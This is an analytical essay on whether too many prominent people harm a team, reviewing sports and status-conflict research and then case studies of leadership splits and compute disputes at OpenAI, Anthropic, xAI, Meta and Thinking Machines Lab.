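Even if the basketball estimates are right, the harm from having too many stars is fairly small. The estimates imply that a team with 64% top talent, about the highest share in the data, would have a win rate 7 percentage points lower than a team with the share that wins most. That is about six fewer wins in an 82-game season, and the team would still do no worse than one with 24% top talent.

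Using a squared term to find a decline has a more basic problem, which Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014) explained in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, a post on their statistics blog Data Colada. A regression fits a curve as closely as possible to the data, even if the curve has the wrong shape. If each added star helps less than the last but never does harm, the best-fitting quadratic will still bend, and it may bend so far that it turns down.

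Suppose teams with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 stars win 20, 32, 36, 38 and 39 games, so every extra star helps. The best-fitting quadratic is roughly 20.8 + 11.3·s − 1.7·s², where s is the number of stars, and it peaks at 3.3 stars. It predicts about 39.1 wins for a team with three stars and 38.4 for a team with four, though actual wins rise from 38 to 39. With enough teams in the sample, the coefficient on s² would be statistically significant, and a careless researcher would conclude that the fourth star did harm.

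Nelson and Simonsohn proposed fitting two straight lines instead, one up to the peak of the quadratic and one beyond it. If too many stars harm a team, the second line should slope down by more than chance would explain. Swaab and colleagues ran this test on all three sports after Nelson and Simonsohn contacted them. The second line sloped down significantly for basketball (p = 0.026), but the decline for football was not significant (p = 0.53). Baseball again showed no decline, as predicted.

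Simonsohn later improved the test. In *Two-lines* (2017), he wrote that splitting the data at the peak of the quadratic was the worst of the methods he compared for detecting a real U shape. The football test could therefore have missed a real decline, but a weak test's failure to find a decline is not evidence for the original claim.

*Never Too Much* (Gula, Vaci and colleagues, 2021) then applied the improved test to the same ten basketball seasons and to 64 seasons going back to the 1950s.

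| | Ten seasons | 64 seasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team-seasons | 297 | 1,417 |
| b2 in the quadratic | −1.49 | −1.13 |
| Peak of the quadratic | 52% top talent | 62% top talent |
| Highest share in the data | 64% | 67% |
| Team-seasons beyond the peak | 27 | 13 |
| Slope of the second line | flat | rising (p = 0.013) |

Both quadratics have a significant negative coefficient on the squared term (b2), which would count as evidence of too much talent by the original method. But very few teams were beyond either curve's peak, and in the longer series the second line rises. A logarithmic curve, which flattens but never falls, usually fitted the data better. Gula and colleagues also checked different periods separately, in case rule changes had hidden a too-much-talent effect, and found little sign of one.

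*Never Too Much* (Long, Graf and Bilalić, 2024) found something similar in football, using 780 data points from seven European leagues over 42 seasons. Teams with more skilled players had more success, even among the teams that had the most of them. These were clubs, whose players train together all year, so a national team that meets for a few weeks might still do worse with too many stars. Merim Bilalić also worked on the basketball reanalysis, so the two replications aren't fully independent. Even so, I wouldn't rely on the sports studies as evidence that too many stars make a team worse.

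The Wall Street result may have the same weakness. Its turning point, 44.6%, is so precise that it looks like it came from the formula for the curve's peak. If so, showing that ratings really fell would require fitting a second line to the data past that point.

The sports studies are weak evidence about conflict. Swaab and colleagues inferred rivalry among basketball players from poor coordination, which they measured by assists, shooting percentage and defensive rebounds. They didn't measure directly whether players competed for rank. Making shots is also a large part of winning, so we should expect their measure of coordination to correlate with results. The replications looked at results, but a team can win even when its players dislike each other.

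### Powerful people who have to agree

Hildreth and Anderson (2016), in *Failure at the top*, came closer to measuring conflict. According to Entis, in *Study*, they divided real executives into groups of four by rank, with the four most powerful together, then the next four, and so on. Each group had to choose one of four candidates for a senior management job. The groups with the most powerful executives agreed less than half the time, while those with the least powerful agreed 86% of the time.

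Hildreth and Anderson also gave power to students at random, and groups of powerful students were again less likely to agree in a difficult negotiation. The random assignment removes most other explanations for the gap among senior executives, who may know more about the job, have departments to protect, or be older and more stubborn.

In another experiment, some students became leaders who could judge other students' work and decide their pay. The leaders then worked in threes to design a new product, and independent judges rated their ideas the least creative. Yet students who had been given power did better than the others when they worked alone, according to Government Executive's *Powerful People are Terrible at Making Decisions Together* (2016). So the groups did badly because their members had to work with other people who had just been in charge, not because power had reduced their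 effort or ability.

Hildreth and Anderson's analysis suggests that the powerful groups had more trouble agreeing because they fought more over status, concentrated less on the task and shared less information. But the disagreement may have come first, since people who can't agree on a candidate may start to argue about whose judgement counts. The setting was also artificial, because the groups met briefly, their members had little to lose, and nobody senior could break a deadlock. Still, random assignment makes this the best evidence in this section that putting powerful people together causes conflict.

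### Whether a clear ranking helps

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Sports Teams May Lose Out From Having ‘Too Much Talent’*, Swaab and colleagues suggested that organisations whose staff depend on one another could hire a better mix of top talent and others, or train people in formal roles, ranks and responsibilities. If the trouble comes from people competing for rank, such training could help by making clear where each person stands.

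A 2018 meta-analysis by Lindred Greer and colleagues pooled 54 studies and found that teams with more hierarchy performed slightly worse on average, with a correlation of about −0.08. These teams also had more conflict, which helped to explain the result. Hierarchy did more harm where membership was unstable and where people could change rank, both of which are common in a fast-growing lab. This suggests that people may fight over rank when they think they can change it. The average effect is tiny, though, and is no reason to expect a lab to do better without managers.

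Bendersky and Hays (2016) also studied student teams, and found that a status dispute can help a team whose members don't agree on their status order. Quartz's *Fighting for status can be productive* reports that they asked MBA students to rank their teammates by respect and prestige, measured how closely the rankings agreed, and compared this with the amount of status conflict and the team's final grade. Bendersky told Government Executive (2017) that without such a dispute, people tend to defer to whoever is male or dominant, which often has little to do with competence. In teams where everyone already knew the order, challenging it was merely disruptive.

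That's no reason to start such disputes in a lab. UCLA Anderson Review's *Who's in Charge* quotes Bendersky and Hays as warning that deliberately provoking status conflict is risky. Student teams also break up at the end of term, whereas the loser of a dispute at a lab must keep working under the winner or leave.

### When to expect trouble in a lab

The theory predicts trouble when a lab's stars depend on one another's work, their rank is unclear and they want a prize that only one of them can have. It doesn't predict that every lab with many stars will split. The studies don't test these three conditions together, and the evidence for each is uneven.

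How much researchers depend on each other varies a lot within a lab. Two well-known researchers can largely ignore each other if they write separate papers, but not if both work on the flagship model, where one may want to change the training data in a way that ruins the other's experiment. Star researchers should therefore get on worse as a lab moves from many small projects to one large one, even if it hires nobody. The evidence that dependence matters comes mainly from the contrast between sports, which became much weaker when the decline in basketball disappeared.

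The MBA teams had no boss, but in a lab the chief executive can set rank. Musk at xAI or Mark Zuckerberg at Meta can announce who reports to whom. That settles who has authority, but it can't make people respect that person. *A Tale of Two Hierarchies* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats power and status as separate for much the same reason. If a chief executive hires a celebrated outsider and puts him above the researcher who built the last model, the organisation chart may be clear while half the staff still take their technical questions to her.

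A lab can also make some prizes less scarce by creating a second research team or putting several names on a paper. But two people can't both have the final say over the same training run, and the title of chief scientist is worth less if four people hold it. The scarcity condition makes the theory easier to test, because it implies that the number of famous people matters less than the number who expect the same job. Twelve stars who work in separate fields and don't want to manage could have less conflict than two who both expect to become chief scientist.

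These studies are more relevant to the people who could plausibly lead a lab or its main research programme than to its whole workforce. Most of the groups studied had between three and about 25 members. A lab has thousands of employees, but its potential leaders are few enough to fit in one room.

If the theory is right, quarrels should start when it becomes unclear who ranks above whom, for example after a merger, the arrival of a famous recruit or the departure of a chief scientist. They should ease once someone with authority appoints a person to the disputed post and the others accept the choice. But if the dispute is over the chief executive's job, the board or whoever else controls the company has to make the choice, because the chief executive can't settle it by appointing someone.

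## Rivalry among founders and senior researchers in AI labs

Rivalry between peers differs from a revolt against a dominant leader, though outsiders tend to call both a clash of egos. In peer rivalry, people of similar standing compete for authority or credit, as when two senior researchers want the same job. Someone above them can end it by choosing between them, and the winner usually stays. In a revolt, colleagues object to one person who has most of the power or is trying to get it. Nobody inside the company can overrule that person, so the others give in or leave, and several may leave without any of them having lost to another.

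Only rivalry between peers supports the claim that labs split because they have too many prominent leaders. An overbearing chief executive can drive people out even without rivals.

Five splits between 2017 and 2026 include both kinds of conflict. They are not independent tests, because Musk was at the centre of two, Altman played a large part in two, and the researcher Andrew Tulloch left two of the labs within a year. Since all five are splits, they can't show how often prominent people work together peacefully.

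### Musk's bid for control of OpenAI, 2017 to 2018

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI had 55 employees and that he wanted to increase its GPUs, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at unfamiliar tasks, would take less than $10 billion of hardware. A charity would struggle to raise that much, so Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever began to discuss a for-profit company, and soon they were arguing about who would own and run it. OpenAI (2024) published many of their e-mails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and others came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets.

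Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own 50% to 60% of the shares. In mid-September he also proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold one seat each, initially giving him four of the seven votes, or 57%. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, because he expected the board to grow to 12 members and probably 16. At 16, his four seats would have given him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

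However, under the same proposal a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, which meant six on a board of seven. Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked every addition and kept his majority indefinitely. He may have sincerely meant to give up control, but the others would have had to trust him to do so.

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. Then, on 20 September, they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he had said he needed to be chief executive so everyone would know who was in charge, although he had also said he hated the job. They also told Altman they didn't understand why the title mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons kept changing. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI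 until they committed to staying. Two days later Altman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and would step away for ten days to think.

OpenAI's internal documents contain unusually strong evidence of status conflict. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both wanted the title of CEO, and the colleagues who knew them best couldn't get a convincing reason from either. Altman eventually got the job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

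But the e-mails also show other motives. According to Zilis's notes from August, Brockman and Sutskever worried about how much time Musk would put in, since he already ran Tesla and SpaceX. They would accept him putting in little time if he had little control, but would give him a lot of control only if he put in a lot of time. They also insisted that no one person should ever control AGI, a concern about safety as much as rank. And they admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had driven their decisions.

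That admission gives some support to Musk's version. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony that the others went back on what they had agreed and wanted as many shares as they could get. He had given OpenAI about $38 million by then or soon after, and thought his stake should reflect it. Altman told the same jury that Musk's proposed split ignored the other founders' work. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman also recalled the founders asking Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Altman said Musk answered that maybe he should pass it to his children. TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that when they refused Musk absolute control, he thought Musk was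 going to hit him. The e-mails deserve more weight than any of this testimony, which the men gave almost nine years later in a case worth billions of dollars.

By November 2017 the founders were also arguing about strategy. Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and the others didn't want to work there. On 6 November Brockman wrote in his private journal that "the true answer is that we want him out". Musk's lawyers obtained the journal and quoted it against Brockman, and OpenAI published longer extracts with its own commentary in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The extracts are unflattering to both sides. Brockman also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

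Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was heading for certain failure against Google. He added that he would either become much more involved or leave, because he didn't want people to think he had more influence than he did. He resigned in February. The trial didn't establish whose account is right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The dispute is now going to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested*.

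OpenAI's plan to grow helped cause this split, mainly because it required money. If the founders had been content with a small research charity, they would have had no shares to divide and less reason to fight over the top job. Fast hiring did not cause the split. OpenAI grew from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to 55 in July, so at least 27% of the staff were new, but the newcomers took no part in the quarrel, and all four men had been there from the start.

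Altman explained his feud with Musk to the New York Times in December 2023. "There is disagreement, mistrust, egos," he said, adding that the closest people have the most bitter fights, as in sects and religious orders (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *Sam Altman sheds light on feud with Elon Musk*). All three words fit the e-mails. The founders disagreed about Tesla, they didn't trust Musk to give up control, and he and Altman both cared about the CEO title. But Altman was a party to the feud, and his explanation conveniently spreads the blame. On the witness stand in 2026, he attributed Musk's later conduct to jealousy. The comparison with sects may explain why quarrels between close allies are so bitter, but it doesn't explain why they start.

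Musk and Altman were peers competing for the same job, but the talks collapsed because Brockman and Sutskever would not let one man have control. Musk had more leverage than an ordinary peer because he was supplying about 70% of the cash, according to Brockman's notes of what Musk said. So the conflict was mainly between a would-be dominant leader and the colleagues who refused him control.

### The group that left to found Anthropic, 2020

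The most detailed account of the next split is a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima republished in 2026. The reporters interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to the leaders, but name none of them. Unless a document is mentioned, the events below depend on these anonymous sources, many of whom had probably taken a side.

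OpenAI was still fairly small, presumably with fewer than the 375 employees it had in early 2023 and far fewer than the 900 Brockman had hoped for by the end of 2020.

After Musk left, Altman and Dario Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. At Musk's request, Brockman and Sutskever had listed employees and their contributions, and between 10% and 20% of the 60 employees then lost their jobs. Dario said he would stay if the two men weren't in charge, and Altman promised that they wouldn't be. Dario then learned that Altman had also told them they could fire him (Altman) if he did badly.

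The rivalry was most intense over the GPT language models, which were then becoming OpenAI's most important project. Brockman wanted to work on them, but Dario, the research director, refused to let him. Dario's sister Daniela, who led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than have Brockman on it. At a staff meeting, Dario gave Radford's reluctance to work with Brockman as one of his reasons, and Radford was mortified that senior executives were using him in their dispute. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

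The theory of status conflict predicts a clash between the two men, because it wasn't clear whether the co-founder outranked the research director, and both wanted influence over the only flagship model.

The two men also fought over credit. Dario was angry to discover that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He was also annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, because Dario had contributed more to it. In November 2019 Altman told the board by e-mail that Dario would become vice president of research, report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return Dario agreed not to denigrate projects that he didn't believe in but others did. Chief executives don't usually promise their boards that a vice president will get equal publicity unless he has asked for it, so the e-mail is good evidence that credit was a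 real issue, even if the anecdotes have been exaggerated.

The truce lasted a few months. Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and they denied it. Altman said another executive had told him so, but when Daniela called that executive into the room, the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. In March 2020 he asked the executives to review one another. Brockman accused Daniela of using bureaucratic processes to get her way, and she rebutted him point by point.

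Dario describes his departure differently. In June 2026 he said there was no reason to argue with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, *Why argue with someone when you don't have*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure*, he has also said he left because he had stopped believing OpenAI's leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements.

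Some evidence suggests that the disagreement over vision was older than the rivalry. In 2016, before he joined OpenAI, Dario argued with Brockman about whom AI developers should tell about what was coming. Brockman thought they should tell the public everything, and Dario thought they should tell the government first on sensitive topics. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Dario considered this close to treason and thought about quitting. Both disagreements took place before there were any GPT models to compete over. However, reporters published these accounts a decade later, so hindsight may have shaped what people remembered.

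The long memo that Dario wrote in his final weeks at OpenAI is better evidence. He divided AI companies into "market" companies, which do good by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address AGI's dangers and opportunities. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo shows that he had a principled objection to OpenAI's direction at the time, rather than inventing one later for Anthropic's marketing. But he was already leaving when he wrote it, so it can't show that principle was his original reason for wanting to leave.

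Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Neither condition was about safety, so this could be a dispute over rank, but someone who thinks the chief executive can't be trusted with dangerous technology would also ask to report to someone else. A demand for a specific safety policy would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but nobody has reported one.

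Status is a weaker explanation for why nearly a dozen other employees left with him, because most of them had no stake in who met Obama or appeared on a podcast. They may have shared his views on safety or been loyal to him, since he had a clique at OpenAI known as "the pandas". Becoming a founder was also attractive in itself.

Anthropic markets itself as the safer alternative to OpenAI, so it benefits if people believe its founders left over principle, while people at OpenAI have reason to prefer a story about hurt feelings. The two accounts are mostly compatible, though. If Altman did make conflicting promises about who would be in charge, he gave Dario both a grievance about rank and a reason to distrust him. Most likely, the two sides did disagree about AI, and rivalry between Dario and Brockman intensified the disagreement until they couldn't work in the same company.

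This is the clearest case of peer rivalry among the five. Altman ranked above both men and could have settled who ran research, but although he tried, he never got them to accept the same arrangement. Growth contributed little to the conflict, because the main antagonists had known one another since 2016 and none of them was fighting over new hires.

### The departure of xAI's co-founders

Musk started xAI with 11 co-founders, several of them prominent. Jimmy Ba, for example, co-wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. By 28 March 2026, all 11 had reportedly left (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). Eight of them left in about three months.

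| Co-founder | Left | Role and reported circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kyle Kosic | mid-2024 | ran infrastructure; joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | researcher, formerly at Google |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | chief engineer; started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | researcher; left for health reasons |
| Tony Wu | February 2026 | led the reasoning team |
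| Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | led research and safety; reported tension over model performance |
| Toby Pohlen | by mid-March 2026 | had led the Macrohard project for a few weeks |
| Zihang Dai | by mid-March 2026 | researcher |
| Guodong Zhang | March 2026 | oversaw image generation |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | led pretraining, the first stage of building a model |
| Ross Nordeen | March 2026 | Musk's "right-hand operator" |

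Coincidence can't explain these departures. Even if each of the last eight had a 50% chance of leaving in any given year, far higher than the rates SignalFire's figures imply for OpenAI or Anthropic, each would have only about a 16% chance of leaving within three months. If they decided independently, the chance of all eight leaving within the same three months would be 0.16⁸, or roughly one in two million. Either some of them left because others had, or they were all reacting to the same thing.

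Peer rivalry is an unlikely explanation for the departures from xAI, because a contest between colleagues normally leaves a winner in place, and none of Musk's co-founders stayed. Pohlen's exit fits this explanation especially poorly, since people who are competing for status don't usually leave just after a promotion. xAI had just put him in charge of Macrohard, its attempt to build an AI agent that could do any office worker's job. He left within weeks, and xAI reportedly paused the project (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). There could still have been rivalries that nobody has described in public, but the press accounts are about pressure from above.

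In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) reported tension inside xAI over the pace of product development and technical demands. She also cited a Financial Times report that Musk was frustrated by low use of the company's "companion" chatbots. The Next Web linked Ba's resignation to demands for better models. None of these accounts names a source inside the company. Ba publicly thanked Musk and said he would stay close as a friend of the team, though former employees who hold shares in a company have good reasons not to criticize it.

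On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). He had also told employees in February that some people are better suited to the early stage of a company. If he meant the co-founders, he may have wanted some of them gone and pushed them out. Whether they chose to leave or were pushed out, the decisive relationship was between each co-founder and Musk.

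SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February, and seven of the eight left in the next eight weeks. The timing suggests that the merger played a part. It may have made the founders rich enough to leave, although SpaceX paid in shares, so the deal itself released no cash. The founders did receive stock in a company that was preparing to go public, possibly as early as June, and they may have found that stock easier to value or borrow against. But a founder who only wanted to cash in might equally have waited for the listing. Money also explains how founders could afford to leave better than it explains why they wanted to. Settling whether money influenced the departures would require the founders' vesting terms and details of any private share sales, neither of which is public.

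The merger may also have mattered because it changed the co-founders' jobs. They had joined a small AI company, and now they worked in a division of a rocket company, which said it had bought them to build data centres in orbit. A co-founder who had no quarrel with anyone could reasonably decide that this wasn't the job he had signed up for.

Only Yang left because of illness. No public evidence suggests that fast hiring caused the other departures, most of which came before Musk's push to hire. By mid-March he was recruiting aggressively and reconsidering candidates xAI had rejected.

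The best explanation is that the co-founders depended on one dominant leader who was dissatisfied with their work, and that the merger prompted most of them to leave when they did. The Next Web reaches a similar conclusion by comparing xAI with Twitter, which lost about 80% of its staff within months of Musk buying it. Musk dismissed many of those people, however, which weakens the comparison. The e-mails from 2017 are more relevant because they show that Musk's insistence on control had split the founders of another lab years before xAI existed.

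### Meta's superintelligence group

Meta is the only one of the five that recruited most of its prominent AI staff quickly. In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put it under Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI. He also recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals at very high pay. Many of Meta's existing AI staff now ranked below newcomers who earned far more. That October, the company cut about 600 jobs from an AI organisation of a few thousand people, but mostly spared the new recruits.

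Yann LeCun's departure from Meta seems to fit the idea that adding prominent people causes conflict. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and had set up Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013. After the reorganisation he reported to Alexandr Wang, who was decades younger and had made his name as an entrepreneur. In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company, and he later told the Financial Times that Wang was inexperienced in research. Prominent researchers who leave rarely criticise the person placed above them so openly.

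But LeCun also had a scientific disagreement with Meta that was several years older. In 2022 he published a paper arguing that machines would need to learn models of how the world works, and he has said for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. Zuckerberg had just spent a fortune on people who build language models. LeCun's opinions did not change when his rank did, which suggests that rank was not his only grievance. He might well have left even if Zuckerberg had put him in charge of the new group and told him to build a better chatbot. The loss of standing probably affected when he left and what he said about it afterwards.

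Meta's AI group was already in trouble before the hiring spree. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Zuckerberg brought in new leaders partly because he was unhappy with the old ones. The new leaders may have made things worse.

Tulloch's departure is less informative. Zuckerberg personally recruited him from Thinking Machines Lab, and he left less than a year later, according to ynet, which puts his pay package at $1.5 billion. He reportedly delayed his exit until Meta had launched its new models. ynet says he may have left to start a company or because Anthropic had made him an offer. It adds that if he went to Anthropic, he must have disliked Meta, since Anthropic couldn't have matched his pay.

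That is speculation, and the reasoning is weak. A researcher who is already rich may choose the more interesting work, and shares in a fast-growing company can be worth more than a larger salary. Waiting for the launch also suggests a fairly orderly departure. Without a statement from Tulloch or a named colleague, his exit isn't evidence of conflict.

Zuckerberg controls Meta through his voting shares, so nobody inside the company could appeal against his choice of leader. His dominance as chief executive let him create a clear hierarchy, but LeCun, one of the people it demoted, didn't accept it. The newcomers and the old staff may have been rivals, but they weren't competing on equal terms, because Zuckerberg had hired the newcomers and also decided who would lead.

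### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati's company is a useful case because it had many prominent researchers but very few employees. It had about 30 people when it launched in February 2025, and many of them, including chief scientist Schulman, had worked at OpenAI. Within a year it had lost at least three co-founders to larger rivals. Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer. OpenAI said the same day that it was hiring Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, and that it had been working on the hires for several weeks.

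These departures show that a lab can lose its founders while it is still small. They are much weaker evidence that the founders were rivals. Murati's wording suggests that she dismissed Zoph, while OpenAI's suggests that he had been planning to leave. Both may be true, since she may have dismissed him for negotiating with a competitor. In that case, OpenAI's offer would have caused the quarrel, and the quarrel would not explain why he looked for another job.

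Press reports conflict on what happened between Murati and Zoph, and they rely largely on unnamed sources. The two probably fell out, since companies seldom announce a friendly departure in the terms used for Zoph's, but it isn't clear whether the cause was rank, the company's direction or his talks with OpenAI. There is even less evidence about Metz and Tulloch. Both had joined a new company with little to sell and then received offers from rivals with far more computing power, so they had good reasons to leave even if they liked their colleagues.

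## Disputes over computing power and research direction

Researchers compete for computing power because they need it to test their ideas. A researcher who thinks she has found a better way to train a model has to train one to find out, and she can't afford the GPUs herself. If her managers refuse to provide them, she can't easily prove them wrong, because the evidence that might change their minds would come from the experiment they turned down.

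At OpenAI, a few executives decide how to allocate computing power. In 2023 and 2024, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), they reset each team's compute budget every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described a similar system in a June 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook*. Each research organisation ties three to five bets into the company's main plan. Leaders give those bets large blocks of compute, and managers get flexible pools for other ideas they believe in. Chen said the company was trying to make the allocation more directive.

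### Compute per researcher

Hiring reduces a lab's compute per researcher only if the number of researchers grows by a larger factor than total compute. In 2017, Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. With that increase, OpenAI could have grown from 55 employees to about 458 before the number of GPUs per employee fell below its starting level.

But the average can rise while many researchers get less. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 10,000 GPUs, and half of each are assigned to its main model. The other 50 researchers have 100 GPUs each. Then the lab quadruples its GPUs to 40,000. The table shows how many GPUs each researcher outside the main model would have, assuming that half the researchers still work outside it. (All the numbers are invented.)

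| | Lab hires nobody | Lab triples its researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main model keeps 50% of compute | 400 | 133 |
| Main model takes 85% of compute | 120 | 40 |

Tripling the staff wouldn't cause a shortage by itself, and neither would concentrating compute on the main model. Together they leave each outside researcher with 60% less than before, even though c/g is 4/3 and the lab's average has risen by a third. More generally, compute per outside researcher changes by

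(c/g) × (1 − m₂)/(1 − m₁),

where m₁ and m₂ are the main model's share of compute before and after.

The researcher's problem gets worse if her tests have to grow with the main model. Suppose nobody will believe a result unless the experiment uses at least 1% as many GPUs as the main model. At first, a test needs 50 GPUs, and she can run two at once. After the expansion, a test needs 340 GPUs, which is the combined share of about nine people. She now has to recruit allies or persuade an executive, so her standing in the lab matters more than before.

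Customers also use computing power, so a lab with a popular product could run short of it for research even if it hired no more researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. He was partly justifying the company's huge spending on data centres, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

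### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the project four years and promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike as writing that this was "not a small amount".

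Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Murati, helped make the decisions. The team published a paper that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew cites a New Yorker report that the team got only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

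These figures don't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. It covered a share of the compute secured by July 2023, and that amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. Assuming the plan was 5% a year and OpenAI's total compute had doubled by mid-2024, the team was due 2.5% of the total, not far above the reported figure. The announcement also said many teams would contribute to the goal, so OpenAI could have counted other teams' work.

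But if OpenAI meant to deliver so little at first, it should have said so when it announced the 20%. Repeatedly refusing requests for extra compute also fits badly with a promise to solve the problem in four years. In the leaders' defence, the team had only about 25 members when it closed, or roughly 3% of OpenAI's headcount in late 2023. Giving it a fifth of the compute would have meant taking a lot away from everyone else.

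Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. He also said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", until they reached a breaking point, according to OODA Loop.

Altman and Brockman thanked him publicly and set out a different approach, which emphasised testing models under development more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into its wider research division. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to the merger but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may have more influence on the model but may also find it harder to object.

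Leike's case is much better evidence of conflict than most resignations. He gave his reasons at the time and said specifically that his team had lacked computing power, and five of Kahn's sources backed him up. All five spoke anonymously, but under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former employees who criticised the company could lose their equity.

The dispute was mainly about safety, but rank also affected it. The five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at OpenAI. Without him, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the trouble had existed from the start. If so, Sutskever's absence made the dispute worse but didn't cause it. OpenAI was hiring quickly in those months, but none of these sources blamed the new hires for the shortage.

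### Tworek, Pachocki and the "code red"

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks. In his memo, he also paused or shelved side projects, including advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*.

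Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left the following month after seven years at the company. He had led its work on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, but now wanted to work on continual learning, in which models keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times investigation republished by The Irish Times, describes his departure and is based on interviews with ten current and former employees. People close to Tworek said OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, which led to a standoff with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. OpenAI took Pachocki's side,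 according to a Wired report summarised in Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*.

Scientific disagreement best explains this dispute. Tworek said he was leaving to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. His new company, Core Automation, says it is developing alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and learning algorithms that go beyond the standard methods (The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*). These plans match what he reportedly asked for at OpenAI, although any founder has to promise investors something new.

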